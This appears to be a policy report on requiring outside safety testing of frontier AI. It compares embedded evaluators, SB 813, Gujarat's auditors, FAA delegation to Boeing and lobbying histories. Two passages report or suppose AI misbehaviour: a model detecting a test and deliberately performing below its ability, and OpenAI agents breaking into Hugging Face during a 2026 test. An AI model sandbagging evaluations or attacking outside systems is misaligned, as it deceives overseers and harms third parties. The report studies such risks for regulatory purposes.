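METR is funded by donations and takes no fees from AI companies, though they give it access and free tokens for its tests. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, but says the money should in the long term come from "pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter asking that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with the developers. Accenture would struggle to meet that condition, because it agreed in December 2025 to sell its clients services built on Anthropic's models.

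The table compares these terms with those of SB 813 and the design by Kalkar and colleagues.

| | SB 813 | METR at Anthropic | Kalkar and colleagues' design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the assessor | A state agency | Anthropic | An oversight body |
| Who selects it for a job | The developer, if it wants one | Anthropic | A separate fund |
| Who pays | The developer | METR's donors | All developers, through the fund |
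| What it may see | Whatever the developer agrees to | Most of what Anthropic's risk assessors see | Whatever the approved plan requires |
| Who receives a bad result | The developer | Anthropic, and the public after redactions | The developer and the oversight body; a summary for the public |

### Why developers offer this, and why critics object

Amodei supports embedded evaluators mainly because companies need a way to check on one another. A developer that slows down for safety loses ground if its competitors only claim to have done so, and outsiders working in every company could confirm that each has actually slowed down. He also thinks companies can move faster than legislatures. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as writing, "Unfortunately, passing laws can take time."

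Private assessors appeal to developers for other reasons too. They can pay enough to hire people who understand a developer's models, and a contract can protect its secrets. A developer also has less to fear from an assessor it chose than from a government office that can block a release, and certification might help it in court.

However, Anthropic has asked for more than voluntary checks. In June, Amodei called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties and a government agency able to block or withdraw dangerous models, according to The Decoder. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed auditing and embedded evaluators among the principles for a federal law. Treating Anthropic's offer as just a way of avoiding regulation would therefore be unfair, although the same offer from a less willing company could serve that purpose well.

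Critics' most basic objection is that an embedded evaluator has no power. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, write that independent evaluators "can look and warn, but not stop". Amodei compares them with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors work for an agency that can give the bank orders. Even they can grow too close to the banks they supervise. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to examine its own failures. One employee told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in."

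Kalkar and colleagues cite research which found that many evaluators share friends, former employers and ideas about risk with the developers' staff. They worry that such a group will test for the dangers that developers find interesting, such as AI-designed weapons, and neglect harm from ordinary use. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, has different politics but similarly complains that METR is too close to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR refuses company money, but that only partly addresses these concerns.

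### Gujarat's factory auditors

The best evidence on whether payment corrupts auditors comes from India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly report by a private environmental auditor, whom each factory chose and paid. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

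Their two-year experiment covered 473 factories. The researchers randomly chose about half to stay under the old rules. For the others, they changed several things at once:

1. They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. They sent independent technicians to repeat a random sample of the auditors' readings, usually soon after the original visit.
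4. In the second year, they paid auditors more if the repeat readings showed that their reports were accurate.

The technicians also took repeat readings at factories under the old rules. Auditors there had reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the repeat readings showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false reports fell just below the limit, so the auditors evidently knew what number their customers needed.

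Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same season, and they reported more honestly when the factory wasn't their customer. This is strong evidence that the arrangement mattered more than the auditors' characters, and a good reason not to rely on an AI assessor's reputation alone.

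Pollution also fell at the factories under the new rules, by a modest 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others. Most of the drop came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator could close a factory and tended to save its harshest penalties for extreme cases. Gujarat made random assignment part of its official scheme in 2015.

The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed. Paying auditors from a central fund might achieve little if nobody repeated their readings, or random assignment might account for most of the effect. A legislature that copied only the central fund, because it is the easiest part to explain to voters, would be relying on a measure the experiment didn't test on its own.

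AI testing also differs from measuring smoke. A particle reading has a right answer, which a technician with the same instrument can check the next day. An AI test is in some ways easier to repeat, since an official can run the same questions on the same version of a model without visiting a factory, but repeating it only shows whether the assessor reported the answers correctly. If the questions were too easy, or the model detected the test and performed below its ability, both runs would produce the same misleading score.

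A small market is another problem. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many auditors, so an auditor who upset one factory could work for others. If five AI developers share three qualified assessors, each assessor will deal with the same few companies for years, even with random assignment. Audits were also mandatory for Gujarat's factories, whereas under SB 813 a developer that expected an honest and unfavourable audit could choose not to have one.

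### How Boeing came to certify its own aircraft

When Amodei asked for compulsory testing in June, he based the idea on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. The FAA has long relied on manufacturers' employees for much of that work. Federal law lets it delegate testing, inspection and the issuing of certificates to "a qualified private person". For decades it appointed individual engineers at companies like Boeing. The company paid them, but they dealt directly with FAA specialists.

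In 2005 the FAA adopted a rule that let a manufacturer manage this work itself. The company could select the engineers, who then reported to its managers. Boeing received this authority in 2009. By the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees worked under it, and the FAA office that supervised them had just over 40 staff, or roughly one for every 35 employees.

The FAA had good reasons to delegate. Its acting head told the Senate in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. Boeing's engineers also knew their aircraft better than any official could. But Boeing's share of the work grew during the project. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA at first delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans, and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016.

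Manufacturers wanted the FAA to delegate more. They complained for years that it was slow and kept checking work it had already handed over. In October 2018 Congress told the FAA to delegate fully every function in a company's approved manual, unless an inspection or investigation later showed that safety required a limit. *The New York Times* reported a year later that Boeing had lobbied hard for this. The FAA had approved the 737 MAX in March 2017, so the change can't explain that approval, but it shows that the system was moving toward more delegation. Twenty-four days after the president signed the law, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, and the two accidents killed 346 people.

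In both 737 MAX crashes, a system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled, but had left it out of the pilots' manual. In September 2020, after an 18-month investigation, the Democratic staff of the House transportation committee blamed the crashes on Boeing's technical assumptions, its pressure to finish on schedule, and its habit of concealing information from the FAA.

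The investigators also found that the Boeing engineers who were supposed to represent the FAA had failed to pass on what they knew. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Several of these engineers knew about the test, but the investigators found no sign that anyone told the FAA. In 2013 Boeing employees discussed describing MCAS as part of an older system, since calling it new might bring more scrutiny and more pilot training, and one of the FAA's representatives at the company agreed.

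These engineers may have been honest, but in a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it. The FAA still had some power, but its managers sometimes used it to overrule their own specialists after Boeing objected, including on how well the MAX's rudder cables were protected from engine debris.

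Other reviewers viewed delegation more favorably. A committee of aviation experts appointed by the transportation secretary reported in January 2020 that the system was effective and that the FAA should improve it rather than abandon it. Accident rates had also fallen for decades while the FAA was delegating work. The House investigators found failures by Boeing, its representatives and FAA managers, so it isn't clear that more FAA staff would have prevented the crashes.

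Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each new engineer a company selects to act on the agency's behalf, and give these engineers an adviser inside the agency. A supervisor who interferes with their work can face a civil penalty. Manufacturers have to disclose safety-critical information, and the FAA must check the assumptions behind a critical new feature, including how pilots will react to it, before delegating work on that feature. In 2024 an expert panel created by the same law found that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still influence its members' pay.

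### What the government has to keep

An AI evaluator employed by METR or Accenture is better placed than Boeing's representatives, because Anthropic doesn't set the evaluator's salary or decide on promotions. But the FAA could revoke Boeing's authority, order changes to the aircraft and ground it. A government that hands AI testing to private assessors needs at least as much power to act on their findings. Otherwise the developer decides for itself what to do about a bad report.

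The government also has to hear about the problem. The assessor should send a serious finding to the developer and a public body at the same time, and its testers should be able to contact that body without going through their managers. Boeing's engineers had information the FAA needed, but they had to go through their employer to reach the agency.

Checking the assessors' work takes fewer staff than doing it. If an assessor files 20 results, three of them false, and officials can repeat only four, chosen at random, they have a 51 percent chance of picking at least one of the false ones. An assessor that could lose its licence would be taking a serious risk by filing false results. To repeat a test, officials would need the model version, the settings and the full record of the test, and the law would have to let them obtain these without the developer's consent.

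Repeating an assessor's tests won't reveal that the assessor asked the wrong questions, so the government also needs some staff who design and run their own tests. They should handle cases where nobody has a reliable method yet, such as a new kind of capability, and delegate the work once a method is established. The FAA let Boeing assess a new system before the FAA understood what that system could do. California's agency could make the same mistake with every model, because SB 813 has it supervise IVOs but doesn't provide it with any testers.

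## Public attention as a counterweight to lobbying

Few Californians probably noticed when their legislators removed the safety standards from SB 813 in August 2026. The change concerned who writes the criteria for licensing auditors, which most people have no reason to follow. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that business usually wins disputes that voters don't follow, and that its advantage shrinks once they start to care.

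### Quiet politics

Culpepper studied the rules on hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes, in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. These rules help decide who controls a country's largest firms, but few voters could describe them, and organised managers mostly got the rules they wanted. The final chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, concludes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

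A legislator facing a bill on takeovers has to learn the subject from somebody, and managers know it best. No voter will punish the legislator for deferring to them. Journalists have little reason to explain the subject, so critics with a good argument struggle to reach anyone. Culpepper thinks this deference, together with skilled lobbying, gives managers more influence than their campaign donations do. Once an issue draws public attention, managers still know more than anyone else, but a legislator who sides with them can lose votes, and a rival can win some by attacking the managers. Culpepper contrasts takeovers with executive pay, where managers found it harder to control the rules because newspaper readers understand executive pay and many resent it.

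Managers can also win when nothing happens. *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, describes a Dutch committee that managers dominated. The managers kept their defences against hostile takeovers, which was what they wanted most, even though the committee looked like a failure. A standards committee that spent three years failing to agree on a test for AI models could serve a developer just as well.

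In 2021, after a decade of populist campaigns against large companies, Culpepper revisited the theory and wrote that quiet politics still seemed "alive and well".

In his theory, managers benefit because legislators have nobody else to ask. A public evaluation body with its own experts and the freedom to publish would give legislators another source of advice. This might partly substitute for public attention in years when the issue draws little of it.

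### Caring about an issue and agreeing with a policy

Researchers measure salience in several ways, and the results can differ widely. The simplest is to count news stories, which shows what editors think readers want. Pollsters can also ask people to name the country's most important problem, choose one issue from a list, or rate the importance of each issue separately. Separate ratings tend to produce the highest numbers, since a voter can call ten issues important without ranking them.

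Kalkar and colleagues cite a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll in which 86 percent of Americans supported mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if the standards slowed AI development. At that rate, a district with 200,000 voters would have 172,000 supporters. If one in a hundred of them let the issue decide their vote, a representative who opposed the standards would risk losing 1,720 votes, which would matter only in a close race.

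Politicians can respond to voters' concern about an issue only if they are aware of it. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of senior congressional staff, 6 percent expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues in the November midterm elections, while 93 percent expected inflation and the cost of living to be.

### When business loses

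The best numbers on lobbying success come from the EU. For *Interest group success in the European Union*, Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015) interviewed European Commission officials about 70 legislative proposals from 2008 to 2010. The officials identified 112 disputed issues and 1,043 advocates, counting a group once for each issue it lobbied on. Of these advocates, 651 represented business.

For each issue, the officials placed each group's preferred outcome, the final law and the outcome without a new law on a scale from 0 to 100. A group's success score is the distance between its preferred outcome and the outcome without a new law, minus the distance between its preferred outcome and the final law. In a dispute about tyre noise, for example, manufacturers wanted to keep the existing limits (0), which would have stayed in force without a new law. Environmental groups wanted a much stricter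 limit (100), and the final law was at about 75. The environmental groups scored about 75 (100 − 25), and the manufacturers about −75 (0 − 75).

The table shows average scores. "Citizen groups" are those, like environmental and consumer organisations, whose cause isn't tied to their members' jobs.

| Issues | Business | Citizen groups |
|---|---|---|
| All | −1.8 | 25.2 |
| Little conflict among lobbyists | 9.6 | 15.8 |
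| Much conflict among lobbyists | −8.7 | 28.1 |
| European Parliament only consulted | 23.6 | 14.1 |
| European Parliament shares the decision | −2.6 | 30.8 |

Citizen groups gained ground 65 percent of the time and business 39 percent, but the typical law still ended up closer to business's position than to that of citizen groups. Businesses mostly defended the existing situation, so almost any new regulation counted as a loss for them.

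Business did better when few others opposed it, as Culpepper would expect. But conflict among lobbyists is different from public attention, and when the researchers counted articles in five newspapers, they found no relationship between media attention and success.

That result is weaker evidence against Culpepper than it seems. The researchers tested whether attention helped or hurt lobbyists in general, so harm to business and help to its opponents could have partly cancelled each other out. They also excluded most proposals that the newspapers ignored, where Culpepper would expect business to do best. *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union*, a later book by the same three researchers, again found business no more influential than other interests.

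The finding about the Parliament is relevant to AI testing. The Parliament helped decide the AI Act, but the codes of practice that fill in its details are drafted under the Commission, where business may find it easier to influence the outcome.

Mark A. Smith examined more than 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, a large business association, took a position. According to the journal American Affairs, he found that the Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. Voters often notice issues that unite many kinds of firm, which gives politicians a reason to resist. Smith's finding is therefore a poor guide to narrower lobbying, such as one developer asking for a change to one definition.

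### A scandal that left lasting powers

A 1938 law required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it in the United States. They could start selling after 60 days unless the agency objected. In September 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer reviewing the application, found the evidence inadequate. She repeatedly rejected the application as incomplete, and each time Merrell resubmitted it, the 60 days restarted. Merrell complained to her superiors. In November 1961 the German manufacturer withdrew the drug after doctors linked it to severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 children worldwide.

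Senator Estes Kefauver had meanwhile been trying to pass a drug bill that grew out of his hearings on high prices. In June 1962, government officials, other senators' staff and industry lawyers agreed on a weaker version without his knowledge. On 15 July, *The Washington Post* told Kelsey's story on its front page. Congress strengthened the bill and passed it unanimously, and President Kennedy signed it in October.

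The 1962 amendments required the FDA to approve a new drug before it could go on sale, so a company could no longer start selling one just because the agency's review period had run out. Companies also had to show through "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that a drug worked.

Thalidomide worked as a sedative, so the scandal was no obvious argument for that second requirement. But Kefauver's bill already contained a rule on effectiveness, and *Reputation and Power* (2010), Carpenter's history of the FDA, shows that the agency's officials had been considering effectiveness in their reviews for years. The scandal provided the votes for ideas that specialists had developed with little public attention. Kefauver's proposals to lower prices by limiting drug patents stayed out of the bill despite the scandal.

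The FDA then had to use its new powers after public attention had faded. It had to determine whether drugs approved since 1938 worked, and in 1966 it asked the National Academy of Sciences for help because it lacked the staff. The review covered more than 3,000 products. Manufacturers fought the FDA in court, but the Supreme Court upheld its approach in 1973, and by 1984 the agency had judged about 1,000 of the products ineffective.

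This history supports the view that a body with strong legal powers can maintain a requirement in years when the public pays little attention. It also shows the limits of those powers, since the review took nearly two decades and a public health association had to sue the FDA to speed it up.

### Wall Street after the cameras left

The financial crisis of 2008 led to the Dodd-Frank Act, which President Obama signed in July 2010. Congress left much of the detail to regulators, who had to write roughly 390 rules. Five years later, they had finished only about 63 percent of them, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

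The Volcker rule restricts banks from trading for their own profit. The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec studied who tried to influence it before regulators published their proposal in 2011. The roughly 8,000 letters regulators had received suggest that the public was paying attention, but around nine in ten were copies of a form letter that gave officials little help with drafting. Financial firms, their trade associations and their lawyers accounted for more than three-quarters of the meetings that regulators held on the rule, and consumer, labour and research groups for roughly an eighth.

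Attention returned briefly in 2012, when JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades it had described as hedging, or protection against other losses. The final Volcker rule, which regulators adopted in December 2013, was stricter about hedging than their proposal. The loss probably helped the officials who wanted a tougher rule, though it also gave them new evidence that one was necessary.

Banks also went back to Congress. In 2013 *The New York Times* reported that more than 70 of the 85 lines in a House bill reflected Citigroup's recommendations. The bill would have loosened a Dodd-Frank limit on banks' trading in derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Congress put a similar measure into a large spending bill in December 2014.

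The industry didn't win back everything. The political scientists Nicholas Ziegler and John Woolley argued in 2016 that a network of reform groups, experts and sympathetic officials had defended much of the law after public interest faded. These groups had people who could read a 300-page proposal and write a useful reply, which gave regulators a source of expertise outside the industry.

The drug and banking laws both came out of public anger, but Congress wrote them differently. In 1962 it put the main duty in the statute and gave one agency the decision. In 2010 it left hundreds of decisions to several agencies, and banks could lobby over each of them. Delay also cost a drug company sales, whereas a bank could often carry on as before until the rule was finished. Two cases can't show that these differences explain the outcomes, since the industries and decades also differed, but they are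 a good reason to ask who benefits from delay under any law on AI testing.

### AI and the 2026 midterms

AI was not among the leading voter concerns that AP reported in the November 2025 elections. AP's *In Election 2025, the economy's still the main thing* (2025) covered a survey of over 17,000 voters in three states and New York City, and economic worries dominated.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and METR later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Kalkar and colleagues link louder calls for better evaluation to this and other agent breaches, including intrusions into government data. They describe Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises to embed evaluators as a response to public and political pressure.

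It's less clear how these incidents affected voters. To measure that, a pollster would have had to ask the same question about the safety of AI models before July and again afterwards. Election pollsters asked mostly about data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI companies use to train and run their models.

Accounts of how much AI and data centres influenced midterm voters differed widely. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reported an NBC exit poll in which 23 percent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and 33 percent called them a "major" factor, a total of 56 percent. Crowell & Moring wrote that concerns about AI had played a "seminal role" in the election. But Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote" (Mills, 2026,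 *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

Both results can be right, because voters in the NBC poll could rate several issues as crucial or major. In the exit poll reported by CBS News (2026), about nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. When voters had to choose one issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. Most of the roughly 80,000 voters in the AP Voter Poll also put one of those two first, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). AI evidently mattered to many people but was the main issue for very few.

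The descriptions of the NBC question also differ. Nazzaro and Frazin write that voters rated "data centers", while Crowell & Moring and Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* refer to AI and data centres together. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that "AI data centers" were a major factor for over half of voters. American networks usually pool their exit polls, so this may be the same survey rather than independent confirmation. The wording matters because a voter worried only about electricity bills could say yes to any version, while one worried only about dangerous models might say no to a question about data centres.

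Exit polls also have ordinary errors. *CNN exit polls find voters in key races dissatisfied with Trump* (Edwards-Levy, 2025) explains that pollsters combine interviews at polling places with others done before election day, then adjust them to match the final results, so early figures can change.

### Data centres and model testing

Local votes on data centres gave a much clearer result. Free Press Journal reports that 41 measures to restrict them were on ballots in 10 states, 21 of them in Ohio, and that voters sided against the industry in all but one. In the NBC poll, 76 percent of voters opposed a new data centre in their own community.

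The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65 percent opposed local data centres, for reasons that had little to do with testing AI models. Respondents explained their views in their own words, and 28 percent of answers mentioned harm to the environment, 15 percent quality of life and 10 percent utility costs. Another 13 percent expressed a general distrust of AI and its industry, including one respondent who wanted AI "proven safe" before companies deployed it on a large scale.

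*An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states* (Garekar, 2026) traces that anger to utility bills and fears about jobs. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that a September AP-NORC poll found Americans had grown more worried about AI's effect on the environment over the previous year.

These worries are partly tied to distrust of AI itself. CBS News found that most voters thought AI would do more harm than good, and that those voters tended to oppose data centres. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, said that voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI", but felt that the world was slipping out of their control. In Cygnal's poll, voters ranked AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies as industries that Democrats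 should crack down on.

Politicians can respond to such a general mood in ways that do nothing for testing. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that includes protections for electricity customers from the costs of data centres. The next day, Gottheimer introduced his bill on testing models before release, and it is still in committee. The comparison is a little unfair, because senators had introduced the permit bill in September. But a legislator who votes for cheaper electricity can tell voters they stood up to the AI industry without taking a position on model testing.

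Democrats may also have won for other reasons. CBS News (2026) called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump". Developers can use that to argue that voters never asked for strict AI rules, and a poll about data centres cannot settle the matter.

### What attention can do for a testing requirement

Public attention can get a requirement onto the agenda. The offshore safety rule that MMS had wanted for years took effect only after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. After the midterms, more than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which intends to help write AI bills and assess what went wrong when an AI system fails. But Congress has limited time for the subject. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a single House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. A scandal over Nvidia's chip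 sales to China was also filling the hearing calendar.

Public attention also makes it harder to oppose testing requirements openly. The two largest networks of AI campaign groups spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries and then largely stopped spending, according to an Intercept analysis described in HR NEWS (2026), *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*. Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had wanted his state to be the "epicenter of AI development", but he promised during the campaign to stop issuing permits for new data centres, and still lost.

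The Texas promise also shows why public attention isn't enough. Nazzaro and Frazin report that the advocacy group Public Citizen found the state still issuing some permits after Abbott's announcement, which led officials to shut down an automatic system. Someone had to check whether the state was still issuing permits, which is much easier than checking whether a developer has tested a model properly.

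Voters can demand tests of AI models, but few can tell a good test from a bad one. A legislature can satisfy them with a law that requires "rigorous evaluation" and leaves a committee to define the term after the election. Public pressure is therefore most useful for passing the statute, and much less useful for shaping the detailed rules, access agreements or tests. It also cannot supply the chemists and programmers who do the testing. An angry Congress can appropriate money for them in a month, but the evaluation body still has to find, hire and train them.

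A common objection to relying on scandals is that they produce hasty laws. In July 2002, a month after the telecoms company WorldCom admitted a huge accounting fraud, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act almost unanimously. The legal scholar Roberta Romano argued in 2005 that little research supported several of its rules. One of her examples was the ban on auditors selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, because most studies had found no link between such work and worse audits. Later evidence was more favorable to the law as a whole. John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan concluded in a 2014 review that its costs had fallen over time and that companies' financial reporting seemed to have improved, although they couldn't be sure the law was the cause.

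The 1962 drug amendments have critics too. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the American market had fallen by more than half, and argued that patients lost more from the missing drugs than they gained from stricter testing. Others replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and had also occurred in other countries.

An AI law written in the weeks after an incident could easily require tests only for that kind of failure and miss the next danger. Legislators can reduce this risk by drafting the text beforehand, as Kefauver did. But developers know that Congress may use an existing draft after the next scandal, so they have good reason to lobby over its wording now, while few voters are reading it.

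## Seven attempts to require testing, compared

A law on AI testing can leave the tests to the developer or require someone outside the company to run or check them. Outside involvement takes more control away from the developer, so this section follows that requirement through the seven attempts. The first began in California in February 2024, and the last ended at the White House in September 2026.

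This section sorts evidence that developers changed a clause into three grades. Influence is "shown" if a developer asked for a change, the text then changed to match, and the person responsible acknowledged the request. It is "reported" if journalists describe it from unnamed sources, and "inferred" if a request merely came before a similar change. Such inferences deserve little weight. Tran and colleagues note that studies of large numbers of public comments have found at best weak associations between what people requested and what the final American rules contain.

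### The outside audit in four state bills

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. As introduced, the bill would have required developers of the largest models to test them for the ability to cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and to certify their compliance to a new Frontier Model Division in the state's technology department. The version the legislature passed in August added a requirement that developers hire an outside auditor every year from 2026.

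In July Anthropic wrote to Wiener listing the changes that would win its support. It wanted him to drop the new division and to let the state sue mainly after a disaster, rather than over a developer's precautions beforehand. It argued, as Amodei had, that testing was too young a field for prescriptive rules. In August an Assembly committee removed the division and narrowed the state's power to sue before any harm occurred. Wiener said publicly that the amendments included several of Anthropic's proposals.

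This is the only one of the seven cases that clearly shows influence. The audit stayed in the bill, but the division was the only public office in the plan that might have built its own expertise. Without it, the state would have depended more on auditors the developers hired.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the whole bill. OpenAI told Wiener in a letter that Congress should set the rules for advanced AI, and that a state law could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Eight of the state's Democratic members of Congress asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. He did so on 29 September 2024, but for different reasons. He objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, whatever they were used for, and might give the public a false sense of security.

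Developers' influence on the veto can only be inferred. Newsom's message mentioned that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, so he had the industry's economic importance in mind, but he could have worried about that without anyone lobbying him.

Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, followed in 2025. Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice, and in their June report they favoured transparency and saw value in third-party assessments. In July Wiener amended his bill to add duties for large developers, including a yearly outside audit from 2030. Legislators removed the audit requirement in early September. Anthropic endorsed the bill a few days later, and Newsom signed it at the end of the month.

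Under the final law, a large developer must publish its own safety framework and follow it. Before releasing a new model, it must also summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks and state how far outside evaluators were involved, but it can comply without involving any. The developer sends some further information to the Office of Emergency Services.

OpenAI had written to Newsom in August asking California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. It wanted to avoid overlapping sets of rules. The final law contains a much narrower provision, which lets the state accept a suitable federal standard in place of its own rules on reporting incidents. The resemblance suggests that legislators listened to this kind of argument, but it doesn't explain why they removed the audit. Newsom had already vetoed one of Wiener's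 bills, so Wiener had a strong reason to drop anything the governor might dislike, whether or not a developer had complained about it.

New York's RAISE Act lost its audit requirement even sooner. An early version, sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, required an annual audit, but legislators removed it before both houses passed the bill in June 2025. The bill they passed still prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state's lawyers could have enforced that ban even if the developer had done all its own testing.

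Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after its sponsors agreed to amend it, and the amendments became law the following spring. They replaced most of the text with duties close to those in SB 53, removed the ban on deploying dangerous models, and cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million. But New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

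The bill had faced strong opposition. The AI Alliance called it unworkable. In November, a political committee whose backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it would spend money against Bores's campaign for Congress. The press reported in December that Hochul had at first proposed replacing the entire bill with California's law.

None of this establishes why Hochul wanted the change. A company that already has to comply with California's SB 53 can fairly ask New York not to impose a second set of paperwork, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the result. Hochul also had to consider the federal government. About a week before she signed, Trump had ordered federal officials to challenge state AI laws in court, and if New York's law matched California's, New York would at least not be the only state defending that approach.

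In July 2026, Illinois, which has no AI testing body of its own, enacted the kind of outside audit requirement that had failed in California and New York. According to Kalkar and colleagues, SB 315 requires qualified professionals to audit large developers' catastrophic risk assessments every year from 2028.

The survival of the Illinois audit clause was not necessarily a defeat for the developers. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, published that May, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were not only opposing state laws but also lobbying for the ones they preferred. If developers did not object to the audit, its survival is no evidence that anyone resisted them. Showing resistance would require a draft or letter in which a developer tried to remove the clause and failed.

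The late start also makes the audit easier for developers to accept. They have about a year and a half to influence who counts as a qualified professional, and Congress may preempt the law before the first audit.

### A code in Brussels and a promise in London

Between autumn 2024 and July 2025, thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs drafted the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's duties. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed comments.

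The third draft, from March 2025, called for developers of models with systemic risk to obtain an independent outside assessment before release, unless a model could be deemed sufficiently safe. The final text still calls for outside evaluators, with two exceptions. A developer can do without them if its model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been assessed, or if the developer has searched for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any.

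That last exception makes the requirement depend on how many competent evaluators there are and what terms they will accept. A developer that offers a low fee and ten days of access might get no qualified applicants. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers have demanded extremely short turnaround times from outside evaluators, so the clause could realistically fail this way.

Industry criticized the clause while the chairs were drafting it. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, complained that compulsory outside assessment went beyond the AI Act. The association had a point, because Article 55 of the Act requires providers to evaluate their models but does not require an outsider to take part. Google's head of global affairs, Kent Walker, called the code a step in the wrong direction. In April 2025, the US government also pressed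 the Commission to change course.

Developers had better access to the drafters than most other participants. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that track lobbying, found that model providers attended dedicated workshops with the chairs, while many others could do little more than submit written comments and vote on questions. Developers may have obtained the exceptions through this access, but that is an inference. The chairs could also have decided on the exceptions independently because Europe had few qualified evaluators.

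Of the seven attempts, the EU code is the best example of resistance to lobbying. Industry tried to weaken its testing clause and the chairs were free to give in, but most of the clause is in the final text. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then signed the code. Enforcement has only just begun, so it is too early to tell whether the clause works in practice.

Britain started from a stronger position than any other country. It had UK AISI and its large technical staff, and a new Labour government that had promised "binding regulation" in its 2024 manifesto for the few companies developing the most powerful models. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told a *Financial Times* conference that a bill the following year would make developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers.

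*The Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the promised bill because they wanted to stay close to the Trump administration and feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June the newspaper reported a further delay of at least a year, this time because Kyle wanted a larger bill that also dealt with copyright. By late 2026 the government still had not introduced it.

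Outsiders can learn very little about the lobbying behind this. British ministers publish lists of their meetings with companies, but an entry typically describes the subject in a few words and leaves out what anyone requested. The Labour government also had its own reasons to wait, since it was counting on investment and trade with the United States, so developers that disliked binding tests may not have needed to object.

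The delay did ministers little harm because testing went on without the law. UK AISI kept receiving models, and ministers under pressure could point to its work. A capable evaluation body may therefore weaken the case for a testing requirement, at least while developers cooperate.

### The 90-day window

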